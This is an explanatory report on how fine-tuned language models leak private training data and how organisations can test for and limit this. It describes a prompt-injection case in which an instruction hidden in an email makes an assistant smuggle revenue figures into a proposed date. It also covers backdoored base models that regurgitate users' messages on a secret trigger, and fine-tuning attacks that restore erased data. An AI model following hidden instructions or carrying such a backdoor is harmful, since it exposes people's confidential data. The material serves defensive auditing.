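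The models succeeded on 5% to 8% of passages that occurred only once and 45% to 54% of those with three copies. The base models could already complete some of these because Java is repetitive and easy to guess. Compared with the base models, fine-tuning raised the success rate by 2.5 to 5 percentage points for unique passages and 33 to 42 points for those with three copies. Providing more of the preceding text also helped. On the most repeated passages, the largest model's success rate rose from 61% with 100 tokens of preceding text to 89% with 250.

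These rates for unique passages are far below the 34% to 45% for single-copy phone numbers. A phone number is much shorter than 50 tokens of code, so the model has fewer chances to get a token wrong. The Enron experiment also used a learning rate nearly seven times higher, and its figures include anything the base models could already reproduce.

Salerno and colleagues conclude that smaller models are more prone to leaking their fine-tuning data, but their figures support this only for passages with more than three copies. For those passages, fine-tuning added 37 points for the model with 3 billion weights and 31 points for the one with 15 billion. For passages with one, two or three copies, fine-tuning added the most for the largest model. Borkar and colleagues found a more consistent increase in memorisation with size in Qwen models from 0.5 to 14 billion weights. Their results imply that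 a model ten times larger memorises between about 2.5 and 7 times as much.

Much of the text that the code models reproduced was harmless. Among passages with three copies, the largest model reproduced 69% of the licence notices, which are public, and 39% of the ordinary program logic. It also reproduced 55% of the passages that mainly hold data, such as lists of names and values. These are more worrying because in a company's code they can contain passwords and keys. The researchers also found many names and email addresses in the memorised text.

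### Bringing back data from an earlier stage

Fine-tuning can make older training data harder to extract. The largest StarCoder2 model reproduced 45.5% of the tested passages from its original training data before fine-tuning and 15.5% afterwards. *Sleeping Secrets* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that further training can restore access to some of the old data, so a drop in extraction does not show that the data has been erased.

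In one experiment, researchers trained models on pairs of names and email addresses from the Enron data, then on unrelated Wikipedia text until the models gave fewer of the addresses. GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019, could still supply 42 of 100 target addresses. The attacker then had the model guess addresses for a list of names and, without supplying any real addresses, trained a new adapter (a small set of added weights) on the 50 guesses to which the model gave the highest probability. After this training, the model supplied 63 of the 100 target addresses. Across six models with up to 4 billion weights, the gain was between 6 and 21 addresses.

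A control experiment showed that the adapters had not taught the model the missing addresses. Li and colleagues put the same adapters on a matching model that had never trained on the 100 targets, and it supplied 13 correct addresses both before and after. It presumably got these right because company addresses follow a predictable pattern. In another test, the attacker used only names from outside the original data, and none of the guessed addresses was a correct answer for a target. Recovery still reached 57 out of 100. The most plausible explanation is that the Wikipedia training had only partly erased the links between particular names and addresses, but had weakened the model's tendency to answer this type of question. The new adapter would then have strengthened that tendency again.

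This matters to organisations that train in stages, such as a company that fine-tunes a model on customer records one year and on product manuals the next. If the company tests only the final model, it may find few customer details and release the weights or let another team adapt them. Further training by that team could then restore some of the details, perhaps unintentionally. The experiment shows only a deliberate attack, but training on 50 genuine pairs restored slightly more than training on guesses did, and a later batch of similar customer records would contain genuine pairs.

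The attack works only if the attacker can fine-tune the model, can read its token probabilities, and knows the type and format of the data. Recovery fell sharply when the researchers replaced real addresses with random pairings. The attack also gained almost nothing on models that had gone through explicit unlearning, which trains a model to stop giving particular answers.

Similar effects occur in a much larger commercial model, although the evidence concerns published text from its original training rather than its fine-tuning data. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on novels increased the share of a test book that it reproduced exactly, in runs of five or more words, by 2.5 to over 15 times. Some of the test books were by different authors from the one in the fine-tuning data. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*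 (2026) describes ChatGPT producing pieces of New York Times articles after fine-tuning through its public service. Both results show that text can remain in a model that doesn't normally reproduce it.

### What the attacker has to know

Extraction experiments are relevant to attackers who hold part of a record and want the rest. A former employee may have an old email thread without the later replies. A researcher may have medical records with the names blacked out, which is close to the situation Szep and colleagues assume. The usual objection is that the experiments give the attacker too much help, since someone who has the exact 50 or 100 tokens before a phone number often has the number too. That is a fair criticism of the headline rates.

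In an earlier paper, *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (2023), Lukas, Salem and colleagues distinguished three kinds of attacker: those who know nothing about the training records, those who have a sentence with the personal detail removed, and those who also have a list of possible answers. To test the first, they fine-tuned GPT-2 models on court cases, Enron emails and reviews of healthcare facilities. They generated about 4 million tokens from an empty prompt and excluded personal details that the public model had also produced.

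The largest model tested this way leaked 23% of the personal details in the court cases and 7% of those in the emails. About 30% of the details it generated for the court cases, and 35% for the emails, were in the training data. Details that occurred twice as often leaked about twice as often. These models are old and small, but the results show that an attacker can recover personal data without knowing the text that preceded it. However, the attacker gets a mix of real and invented details, often without learning what the record said about the person. If the training data is cancer patients' notes, a correct name alone may be harmful because it links the person to a cancer diagnosis.

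More recent work suggests that attackers can target a particular person without having the full text. *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) tests whether details about named individuals can be recovered from models trained on instructions and answers. Even limited knowledge of the person's context could substantially increase an attacker's success. The wording of standard forms probably helps an attacker less than it seems to. Thousands of records may contain the words "Account number:", so those words don't point to one customer unless a name or an unusual complaint comes just before them.

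A second objection is that researchers use small models and plant repeated records in the training data. The best check on this comes from Borkar and colleagues, who fine-tuned models for one pass over a million short sequences from each of several ordinary datasets, with no planted copies, and excluded anything the base model could already reproduce. A model with 1.4 billion weights memorised 4.6% of the Enron email sequences but only 0.015% of general web text. Duplicated and standardised wording seems to account for much of the memorisation in emails and chats. Planting copies is therefore less artificial for email than it sounds, because real mailboxes contain many signatures, forwarded threads and quoted replies. However, much of that repeated text is boilerplate that doesn't need protecting.

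The small size of the models tested is a gap in the evidence and probably makes the results too reassuring, because memorisation generally grows with model size. The results may also overstate the risk from ordinary users, because most of these attacks assume that the attacker can have the model continue raw text, and membership scores also need its token probabilities. A customer using a chat assistant may have neither. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* reports that models trained as chatbots also tend not to reproduce training text under the standard methods, although attackers can get around this with manipulative prompts or more fine-tuning. A stranger with only a chat window will probably recover little. The risk is much higher from someone who has the weights or a few details of the record they want, especially if that record appears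 several times in the training data.

### Business facts have no fixed wording

Unlike a phone number, which is useful only if every digit is right, a business fact can be reworded in almost any way and still be useful. Suppose three internal emails mention, each in different words, that a company will close its Leeds office in May. Removing duplicates leaves all three in place because no sentence appears twice, and scripts that strip out names and account numbers have nothing to remove. A model fine-tuned on these emails may never reproduce any of them, yet answer correctly when someone asks about the Leeds office.

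Tests that look for exact wording can underestimate this kind of leak. One of Savine's training reports linked kidney failure in newborns to "maternal nimesulide use" (nimesulide is a painkiller). When the model wrote "maternal use of nimesulide" instead, the matching score fell to 54%, though the medical content was the same. Such tests can also overestimate a leak. *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026) cites a finding by Sander and colleagues that how much a model memorises verbatim does not necessarily predict what people can extract by asking it questions in plain language.

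An attacker seeking a fact needs to know what to ask rather than how an email began, but the answer is harder to verify than a phone number. A high probability for a ten-digit number is good evidence that the number was in the training data, because little else would make those exact digits likely. A confident statement that an office will close could come from the emails or be a plausible guess based on public news about the company.

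## Testing a fine-tuned model for leakage record by record

An organisation can try to extract private data from its own model before releasing it, with the advantage over an outside attacker that it knows exactly which records the model was trained on. The usual test gives one average score for the whole training set, and two studies suggest that this can miss serious leaks. In *Leak It*, Maricato (2026) found that models reproduced email addresses from particular documents even though average scores showed almost no leakage. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) ran statistical tests and extraction on the same records and found that the test results poorly predicted which records would be extracted.

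### How membership inference works

A membership test judges whether a record was in the training data. The simplest one looks for an unusually low loss, but a standard polite reply has a low loss in almost any model. A better test compares the record's loss under the fine-tuned model with its loss under a reference model that never trained on it, most obviously the base model.

In an invented example, a letter to a debt-advice service has an average loss per token of 3.0 in the base model and 2.1 in the fine-tuned one, a drop of 0.9. The loss on a standard reply drops only from 1.3 to 1.2. The tester sets a threshold of 0.5 and counts any record with a larger drop as a training record. To find out how often this rule is right, the tester applies it to 1,000 training records and 1,000 records the model has never seen. If 300 of the training records pass the threshold, the true-positive rate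 is 30%. If 10 of the unseen records pass, the false-positive rate is 1%. A higher threshold lowers both rates.

*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) improved this comparison by ignoring every token that the fine-tuned model predicts correctly. The base model usually predicts those tokens well too, so they provide little evidence of membership. For the remaining tokens, the method adds up the increases in the correct token's log-probability after fine-tuning and divides them by the sum of the decreases. A high ratio suggests that the record was in the training data. In a test on news articles with a fully fine-tuned GPT-2, the method detected 82.6% of training records at a 1% false-positive rate, while the plain comparison of losses detected 14.7%.

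When models were trained with LoRA adapters, detection fell from 99.0% to 17.6% on Llama-2 with 7 billion weights and from 82.6% to 1.5% on GPT-2. However, Ilić and colleagues tried only one adapter setting, and the models that leaked phone numbers from the Enron emails had also been trained with adapters.

### What an average hides

Researchers often summarise a membership test by its AUC, the chance that a random training record scores higher than a random unseen one, which is 50% for guessing. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) show why averages can mislead by comparing two imaginary attacks. The first is always right about 0.1% of users and guesses about the rest, while the second is right 50.05% of the time about any user. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first is dangerous, because it is certain about a few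 people.

The same thing can happen with a fine-tuned model. In this invented example, a company tests 1,000 training emails and 1,000 unseen ones. The scores of 990 training emails look like those of the unseen emails. The other ten are complaints that customers sent repeatedly. They score higher than every unseen email, and the model can reproduce them in full. The AUC is 0.99 × 50% + 0.01 × 100%, or 50.5%, which is close to the 50% expected from guessing. If the company instead sets the threshold so that only one unseen email in 1,000 passes, about 11 training emails pass, compared with one expected from guessing. The company can then read those 11 emails and find the repeated complaints.

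False positives also matter because most people an attacker might ask about were probably not in the training data. Suppose 100 of 10,000 people wrote to the debt-advice service. A test with a 30% true-positive rate and a 1% false-positive rate would correctly pick out 30 of them and wrongly pick out 99 others. In *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks*, Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) argue for reasons like this that these tests overstate the risk and lead organisations to adopt protections that make their models worse. Among other conditions, they want at least 95% of positive judgements to be right when one candidate in ten was in the training data.

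Their review covers classifiers rather than language models, but its standard is easy to apply to Ilić and colleagues' figures. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, about 99% of positive judgements would be right for the fully fine-tuned Llama-2, and about 83% for the adapter version. So this part of the criticism holds for the adapter but not for full fine-tuning.

### Tests that detect the date or the topic

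A membership test needs unseen records for comparison, and choosing them badly can make the result meaningless. If a company trains on emails from 2025 and uses emails from 2026 as the unseen group, the two groups will mention different products, prices and dates, so a program could tell them apart without querying the model. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) found this flaw in widely used benchmarks, where such "blind" classifiers beat the published attacks. On WikiMIA, a benchmark of Wikipedia text from before and after the models' training cut-off, Maricato's blind classifier reached an AUC of 97% using only the words in each document. *FiMMIA* (2025) checked several newer text and image benchmarks and found severe differences between the two groups in most of them.

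*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) argues that, however good a test is, nobody can measure its false-positive rate without unseen records drawn in the same way as the training records. This is a serious obstacle for an outsider who wants to prove that a company trained a model on their letters.

The company itself can avoid the problem by setting aside a random selection of records before training, so that the two groups differ only by chance. A blind classifier should then score about 50%, so the company can use one to check the split. Setting aside whole email threads or all of a customer's records is best, because otherwise an unseen email may quote one that the model trained on.

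### Identifiers from individual documents

Maricato tested Pythia, a family of open models trained on a public text collection called the Pile. These are base models, so the results concern general training rather than fine-tuning, but the method works on both. In the first part of the study, Maricato took documents from the Pile's official training and test sets and had the models continue the opening of each one many times. Maricato then measured how closely the continuations resembled one another or the real text. Adding these measurements to a blind classifier raised its AUC by less than two percentage points, which could be due to chance.

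The second part used 500 training documents, 300 containing an email address and 200 a phone number. Maricato gave the model the text just before the address or number, generated 32 continuations and checked whether any contained it exactly. Some addresses are so common that a model might produce them after any text, so Maricato repeated each query with text from an unrelated document. A document counted as leaked only if the model produced the identifier after the document's own text but not after the unrelated text.

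By this measure, the largest model, with 6.9 billion weights, leaked 83 of the 500 documents, or 16.6%. The smallest, with 410 million, leaked 5.6%. Email addresses leaked about twice as often as phone numbers. Documents of code or markup leaked 35.8% of the time, compared with 12.1% for ordinary prose. Removing near-duplicate documents before training made no measurable difference, although the test was too small to detect a reduction of a few percentage points.

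The control passage is unrelated to the person and does not contain their name or employer, so it cannot show whether the model worked out an address from those details. Li and colleagues' control model supplied some Enron addresses it had never trained on, so some of Maricato's 64 leaked email addresses may also be good guesses. An organisation testing a fine-tuned model can check for such guesses by putting the same question to the base model. Maricato also measured the average scores and the extraction on different sets of documents, so the study does not directly show an average hiding a leak in the same records.

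### Canaries and exposure

A canary is a made-up record that the tester places in the training data to see whether the model leaks it. *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method and used it on Smart Compose, the Gmail feature that suggests sentence endings. The tester generates the canary's secret at random, so the model can predict it better than chance only by learning it from the training data.

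Their measure, exposure, can detect memorisation before the secret appears in any output. In one experiment the canary was "The random number is 281265017". The tester computes the probability the model gives to this sentence with every possible nine-digit number in it, and ranks them from most to least likely. Then

exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the true secret).

There are a billion nine-digit numbers, and log₂ of a billion is 29.9. If the true number ranks first, the exposure is 29.9 − log₂ 1, or 29.9 bits, which is the maximum. If it ranks 500 millionth, the exposure is 29.9 − log₂ 500,000,000, or 1 bit. Each extra bit halves the number of guesses an attacker needs.

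An exposure of 1 therefore means that the model has revealed nothing. Jagielski (2023), in *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure*, calculates that canaries in random order have a median exposure of 1 and a mean of about 1.44, and that a quarter of them exceed 2 by chance, so a single canary at 2 bits is no cause for alarm. High exposure doesn't guarantee extraction. The number in the experiment ranked first, but the model's most likely next digit after "The random number is" was 0, so a user who accepted its top suggestion would not have seen the secret.

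### Statistics and extraction on the same records

Noor and colleagues used canaries to compare statistical scores with actual extraction. They fine-tuned four open models of 1 to 2 billion weights with adapters, making three passes over 75,000 ordinary examples and 800 canaries. Each canary was an email address or phone number with the text that had come before it, and appeared between 1 and 50 times. Another 1,000 similar records stayed out of training for comparison. The attacker supplied the preceding text and took the model's most likely answer. This table gives the share of canaries recovered, averaged over three training runs:

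| Model | 1 copy | 2 copies | 5 copies | 10 copies | 20 copies | 50 copies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0% | 0.2% | 16.4% | 64.4% | 94.7% | 100% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.8% | 9.1% | 46.9% | 88.1% | 94.0% | 100% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.1% | 7.7% | 61.7% |
| VaultGemma-1B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6.3% | 45.8% |

Ten copies exposed most canaries in Gemma-2 but almost none in Gemma-3. Training settings also mattered. In separate runs with settings chosen for task performance, Gemma-3 leaked about 30% of canaries that appeared only once, though this varied a lot between runs. A number of copies that is safe for one model and one set of settings may be unsafe for another.

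Gemma-3 is also a real example of an average hiding a leak. In the runs in the table, a recent membership test distinguished its canaries from the unused records with an AUC of 51%, barely better than guessing. Yet the model leaked most of the canaries that had 50 copies.

Noor and colleagues then tested whether the scores could predict which canaries would be extracted. Across the models trained without differential privacy, the same membership test had an AUC of only 54%. Loss and exposure did better, at 69% each. Their results were probably so close because the study seems to have calculated exposure by ranking each canary's loss against the losses of the unused records, which adds little to the loss itself. Ranking a phone number against other numbers substituted into the same sentence, as in *The Secret Sharer*, might predict extraction better.

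The study has other limits. Its canaries trained the models to fill in a missing private field, which probably made extraction easier than it would be from ordinary emails. It also mixed all six repetition levels in each run, and *Unmasking the Secret Code* (Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, found that canaries affect one another. In one of its experiments, canaries with four copies had a median exposure of 3.4 bits when all the canaries had four copies, but reached the maximum of 13.3 bits alongside more frequent canaries.

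The position of the secret made an even bigger difference. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained a model with 20 billion weights to sort bank customers' questions and write out a four-digit code. When the code also appeared in the training input, the model learned to copy it from there. Median exposure then stayed below 1.2 bits when the testers hid the code, even after 64 copies in the training data. When the training input left the code out, the median reached the maximum by 16 copies. A company that uses the wrong kind of canary could overestimate or underestimate leakage.

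### A test before release

An organisation could combine these methods as follows.

1. Before training, remove duplicates and set aside a random selection of whole threads or customers. A false-positive rate of 0.1% means one record in 1,000, so several thousand unseen records are better than a few hundred.
2. Add canaries that look like the real secrets and appear in the same part of the training example. Repeat them about as often as real details recur, spread them through the data, and keep a matching set out of training.
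3. Train with the settings planned for the released model, then check that a blind classifier can't tell the training records from the unseen ones.
4. Compare the fine-tuned model with the base model on both groups, and report the true-positive rates at false-positive rates of 1% and 0.1%. Read the records that score highest.
5. For each training record that contains a secret, supply the text before it and generate many continuations. Put the same questions to the base model, and count the secrets that only the fine-tuned model produces.
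6. Remove or redact the records that leak, train again from the base model and repeat the test.

Extraction is cheap enough to run on every relevant record. Maricato estimates that generating 32 continuations costs about two cents per document at commercial prices, so testing all 50,000 emails in a support archive would cost roughly $1,000. Testing a sample is less conclusive, because even if none of 1,000 randomly chosen emails leaks, up to 0.3% of the archive, or 150 emails, could still leak.

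A leak that the base model does not reproduce is strong evidence of a problem, but a clean result is weaker evidence of safety because it covers only one version of the model and the prompts the testers used. A different prompt might draw out a record that theirs missed, and further fine-tuning might bring back one that the model seemed to no longer reproduce. A search for exact strings would also miss a leak that the model paraphrases, such as the planned closure of an office.

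## A company assistant trained on every department's documents

Inside a company, whether an answer counts as a leak depends on who receives it. HR staff use salary figures every day, but the company's assistant leaks those figures if it gives them to a salesperson. In *Position: Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) propose a strict rule to prevent such leaks. Microsoft applies a version of the rule in one of its products.

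In one example, a company fine-tunes a single model on its internal documents, including HR files on pay policy, and gives all staff access to the model. Bob works outside HR and can't open those files, but he can ask the model about pay, and it may answer from what it learned in training.

Bhatt and colleagues did not test this scenario or give a leak rate for it. They rely on earlier extraction studies and on an argument about the purpose of fine-tuning. A company fine-tunes a model so that it absorbs how the company works, including its pay policy. The model could therefore give Bob the substance of a policy without reproducing a sentence from any file. This is plausible, but we can't tell from the argument how often it would happen.

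### Why file permissions do not survive training

On a file server, each document has an access control list, which names the people and groups who may open it. The server checks the list every time someone asks for the file. Training combines the documents in a way that makes this check impossible. In the simplest form of training, the weights after *T* steps are

*W*ₜ = *W*₀ − *η*(*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*ₜ), with *t* = *T*,

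where *W*₀ is the base model's weights, *η* is the learning rate and each *g* is the correction computed from one batch of documents. A payroll file might raise a particular weight by 0.003 and a sales manual might lower it by 0.002. The model stores only the net change of 0.001, with no label saying which document caused it. Its answers depend on many such weights together, so software can't trace a sentence back to a file and check that file's list.

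Engineers can't easily remove the restricted knowledge from the model either. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this knowledge as so entangled with a model's general abilities that separating the two cleanly would make the model worse.

Many companies already run data loss prevention software, which scans outgoing text for sensitive material such as financial data. It may recognise a salary figure in the assistant's answer, but it can't tell whether the figure came from the payroll file or a public job advertisement. Bhatt and colleagues also reject differential privacy for this purpose. Differential privacy limits the influence of single records, but a pay policy may be spread over hundreds of them. They argue that hiding the influence of that many records would make the model useless.

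### A condition on who may query the model

The proposed rule ignores what the model has memorised and looks only at what went into it. Let *D* be the set of private documents used to fine-tune a model, and let *R*(*d*) be the set of people who may read document *d*. A person *u* may query the model only if

*u* ∈ *R*(*d*) for every document *d* in *D*.

Someone who lacks access to even one training document can't use the model. The rule also requires a base model trained on public data, since otherwise the base model could reveal secrets too. If both conditions hold and the access lists are right, the fine-tuned model can't reveal a document that the user had no right to read.

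Suppose a company with 5,000 employees trains a model on 20,000 guides that all of them may read, plus one memo about a planned merger that only six may read. Under the rule, only those six may use the model. If the company leaves out the memo, all 5,000 may use it.

A payroll table is harder to handle because the 12 people in the payroll office may open all of it, while everyone else may know only their own salary. The rule treats the table as one document, so employees outside the office may not use a model trained on it, even to check their own pay. An ordinary database lookup that returns only the employee's own row would serve them better.

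Suppose someone from the payroll office asks the assistant about a salary in a group chat with two salespeople. She may query the payroll model when she is alone, but in the chat the salespeople would also read the answer. Bhatt and colleagues therefore apply the condition to every participant, so that each must have the right to read all the documents used to fine-tune the model and all those the assistant retrieves for the answer. If no fine-tuned model meets this condition, the assistant has to use a public one.

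Their examples are emails and shared documents, and for a shared document they count everyone who can read it. A chat probably needs the same treatment, but someone who joins next week may be able to scroll back to today's answer, and a check made today can't prevent that.

An assistant that checks only the permissions of the person asking can still leak data to someone else. In one attack on an email assistant, Bob emails Alice to suggest a meeting and hides an instruction in the message telling the assistant to look up a project's revenue and propose the date that matches it. When Alice asks for a draft reply, the assistant finds revenue of $7 million in her files and suggests 7 May. Alice sees an ordinary date and sends the email. Under the participant rule, the assistant could not use the revenue file without Alice's explicit consent, because Bob is not allowed to read it. Microsoft describes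 retrieval in its standard Copilot assistant as limited to content "the current user is authorized to access", which checks Alice's permissions but not Bob's.

### One adapter per department

The simplest way to follow the rule is to train one model on documents that all staff may read. Everyone can use it, and it may pick up the company's terminology and house style. However, it won't learn how the lawyers draft contracts or how HR handles complaints, which may be what the company wanted a fine-tuned model to learn.

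A company can instead train a separate adapter for each permission group and load the HR adapter only for HR staff. But people belong to several groups, so if the company wanted a single adapter to cover everything a person may read, it would need one for each combination of groups. Ten groups have 2¹⁰ − 1, or 1,023, non-empty combinations, and each group's documents would go into 512 of those adapters. If every group had the same amount of text, training would take 512 times as much computation as training ten single-group adapters, and correcting one HR file would mean retraining 512 adapters. Storage is a smaller problem, since 1,023 adapters of half a gigabyte each take up about 500 gigabytes.

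Few companies would need all 1,023, because they can skip any combination that no employee or group chat has. But Segal, Shabtai and Elovici warn in *DOMBA* that a separate model for each access level may perform poorly, because each has little data to learn from.

Other designs keep the ten adapters and combine them when someone asks a question. *AdapterSwap* (Fleshman, Khan and colleagues, 2024) proposed an early version, which also lets a company delete documents by replacing only the adapters trained on them. *AC-LoRA* describes a later system that selects adapters by the user's permissions and by how closely each adapter's training documents match the question. If it selects more than one, it merges their responses, giving more weight to closer matches.

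This avoids the 1,023 adapters, but for every question the software must check that the user is allowed to use each adapter in the mixture. If the server merges the HR and legal adapters for one user and reuses the merged copy for a lawyer without HR access, it may leak HR data. Adapters trained separately may also work badly together. Merging with a model from outside the company adds the risk of deliberate theft. *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (Shaaban and Elmahallawy, 2026) cites an attack that merges a maliciously trained model with a normal one to extract personal data.

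Their own system, LOCKET, switches between adapters instead of merging them. Requests with a valid key go to an adapter trained on the full private data, and all others go to a protected adapter, such as one trained on a copy with personal details masked. In tests on models with up to 8 billion weights, the system chose the right adapter every time. It can't stop someone with a stolen key until the company revokes it, and Shaaban and Elmahallawy leave misuse by authorised staff out of scope.

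LOCKET also doesn't meet the rule that Bhatt and colleagues propose. Masking the names in a merger memo doesn't hide the merger, so the protected adapter could still reveal it to people who aren't allowed to read the memo. A company with ordinary logins may not need a trained component to choose the adapter, because a conventional program can choose it by looking up the user's groups.

*Permissioned LLMs* (Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to check whether such designs keep departments' data separate. Its measure, access advantage, has one version based on membership inference and another based on how useful the model's answers are. The paper uses it to test three designs on five public datasets. The measure is useful for catching faults, but a design with a good average score could still leak information from one document.

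### Teaching the model to refuse

A company could also train one model on everything and teach it to consider the user's role before answering. This requires only one model, but the model learns to restrict its answers through training and can fail to do so. *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach alongside separate classifiers that judge whether a role may have an answer. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting, a separate checking step and fine-tuning on database access rules. It found persistent errors, with models granting requests they should have refused and refusing ones they should have granted.

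Wrongly refusing a request wastes an employee's time, but wrongly granting one may reveal the merger. For such a secret, checking requests with ordinary software before the model runs is much safer than relying on the model's learned behaviour.

### Leaving restricted documents to retrieval

The company can keep restricted documents out of training and let the assistant retrieve them when someone with permission asks. This works well for the merger memo, which the assistant can quote to the six people allowed to read it. If one of them leaves the project, the company can take that person off the list, and the change applies from the next question. The fine-tuned model can still write in the house style, but the company loses any skill the model could have learned only from the restricted files, such as how its lawyers settle disputes.

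Permission-checked retrieval follows the access lists even when they are wrong. A salary spreadsheet shared with the whole company by mistake may go unnoticed for years because nobody knows where to look, but an assistant can find it in seconds. Bhatt and colleagues cite a 2024 news story about Copilot customers who discovered that it could let staff read HR documents and the chief executive's emails. Excessive sharing is the likely cause, because Copilot works from existing permissions. Collab365's *Microsoft details what Copilot can access and retain*, which covers guidance from August 2026, recommends reviewing overshared files as part of the rollout.

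The same mistakes affect fine-tuning under the participant rule, but they are harder to undo because the company would have to retrain or withdraw the model after correcting the spreadsheet's list.

### Permissions in Microsoft's tuning products

In May 2025, Microsoft announced Copilot Tuning, which lets large customers fine-tune models on their own files (Chandra, 2025, *Introducing Microsoft 365 Copilot Tuning*). The person making a model first names the security groups that will use it. According to Microsoft's setup instructions, the software then excludes from training any file that those groups can't access. It also suggests other groups that would let the company safely include more material. This is close to the rule that Bhatt and colleagues propose, and because the check happens before training, it can keep secrets out of the model's weights.

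The protection weakens as permissions change. According to Microsoft's administrator guide, the system takes a snapshot of the chosen files and their permissions. A company might train a model in March on a project folder that is open to the engineering department, then restrict the folder to five people in June. The other engineers can no longer open the folder, but they can still query the model that learned from it. The company's data loss prevention and retention policies don't carry over to the snapshot either.

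The owner of a tuned assistant can also change who may use it at any time. The guide does not mention checking the new users against the training files' permissions again, so a company should do this itself. Microsoft advises treating each model as a copy of its training data. An administrator who follows that advice would also review a model's users whenever the permissions on its source files change.

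Microsoft has made a similar promise for a newer service that trains models on a customer's workflows as well as its documents. Microsoft's *Frontier Tuning* (2026) states that only people who could see the underlying data can use models built from it. Microsoft opened the service to more customers on 18 November, but it was still in private preview. The rule may be harder to apply to workflows than to files, because a record of an agent's work can mix material from several documents with different access lists.

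An older Google design for its PaLM models instead assigned reader, writer and owner roles to the tuned model itself, and anyone with the writer role could share the model with others. Roles like these control who can use a model, but whoever assigns them has to know what is in the training data.

### How much is left to train on

One objection to the participant rule is that it removes much of the value of fine-tuning, because a company's most useful knowledge is often in files that only some people may read. Bhatt and colleagues accept that a model trained on all of a company's private data might have no permitted users. They propose choosing the documents and the users together, by looking for a large group of people who share access to a large set of documents.

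Finding the best pairing exactly can take too long in a big company, so they use a shortcut. The software takes each distinct access list in turn and collects every document that all the people on it may read. It then adds anyone else who may read that whole collection. Finally, it multiplies the number of people by the number of documents and chooses the pairing with the highest product. For an invented company with 95,000 documents, the main candidates might look like this:

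| Users | Number of people | Documents all of them may read | People × documents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All staff | 5,000 | 20,000 | 100 million |
| Engineers | 400 | 80,000 | 32 million |
| HR | 30 | 35,000 | 1.05 million |

The shortcut would choose the model for all staff, which leaves out everything specific to engineering and HR. That is a poor result if the company wanted help with engineering. The company can avoid it by setting a minimum number of documents. With a minimum of 50,000, the method would choose the engineers' model. Bhatt and colleagues also suggest that future versions give more weight to important documents or users.

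This works well for a large department whose members share most of their files. It helps less in a small team, or in a law firm where only a few lawyers can open each client's papers. Bhatt and colleagues do not report how much of a real company's archive the method keeps, or how much worse the resulting models are. Microsoft's use of Frontier Tuning for its own HR work is somewhat encouraging. Nathalie D'Hers, the company's vice president for employee experience, reports that successful task completion rose from 13% to 87%. However, the figure comes from a product announcement, and the service also tunes the instructions and software around the model, so fine-tuning may account for only part of the gain.

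For many documents, the rule is also stricter than the measured risk of leakage justifies. In most of the models that Noor and colleagues tested under their main settings, canaries that appeared only once almost never came out. Many files are restricted only because nobody thought to share them, and excluding one of these, such as an old project plan, protects very little. But the sensible remedy is for the plan's owner to open it to more people before training, so that the company keeps a rule it can check and still excludes the merger memo.

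## Downloaded models altered to leak the data they are later trained on

Someone who publishes a base model for download can poison it so that private data used in later training becomes easier to recover. The attacker does not need to enter the organisation's systems or see its files. The organisation trains the model itself, possibly on machines with no internet connection, and the attacker then tries to extract the data by sending questions to the finished model.

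### Recovering users' messages

*Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tests an attack by the provider of the base model. The provider controls the model's training before release, but afterwards can only send messages to the fine-tuned model and read the answers, like any other user.

Each training example in the study pairs a user's message with the answer the model should give. In a support archive, the message would be a customer's email. The attack recovers only the messages. The researchers consider these more valuable than the answers, because someone who has the messages can get good answers from another model.

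Before releasing the model, the provider trains it to repeat messages from its training data when given a secret instruction. At that point the model has seen only the provider's own messages. After the victim fine-tunes it on private examples, the model starts repeating the private messages instead when given the same instruction.

This works because many training programs compute the loss on the whole example, including the user's message, so the model learns to predict what users write as well as how to answer them. A chat service normally shows only the answers, but the secret instruction makes the model write its answer as if it were a user, using what it learned about users' messages during fine-tuning. The researchers checked this by comparing the distribution of words that followed "Please" in the model's answers with the distribution it had learned to predict in users' messages.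 The KL divergence, a measure of difference that is zero for identical distributions, was 0.61 for an ordinary model and 0.11 for an altered one.

The tests covered four open models with 3 to 32 billion weights. The private data was either 5,000 general instructions or 5,000 examples that included financial questions. Almost none of the messages in this data appeared in the data used to prepare the models. In the realistic setting, the attacker guessed common opening words from public datasets and asked for messages that began with them. This recovered up to 76.3% of the messages exactly. In the ideal setting, the attacker knew every opening word and how many messages began with it, and recovered up to 94.9%.

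In a smaller test on a Qwen model with 7 billion weights, the instruction recovered 9.1% of the messages even from an ordinary version, compared with 39.6% from an altered one. Both versions scored 71.3% on MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge, so a company comparing their scores before choosing a model would not have noticed the alteration.

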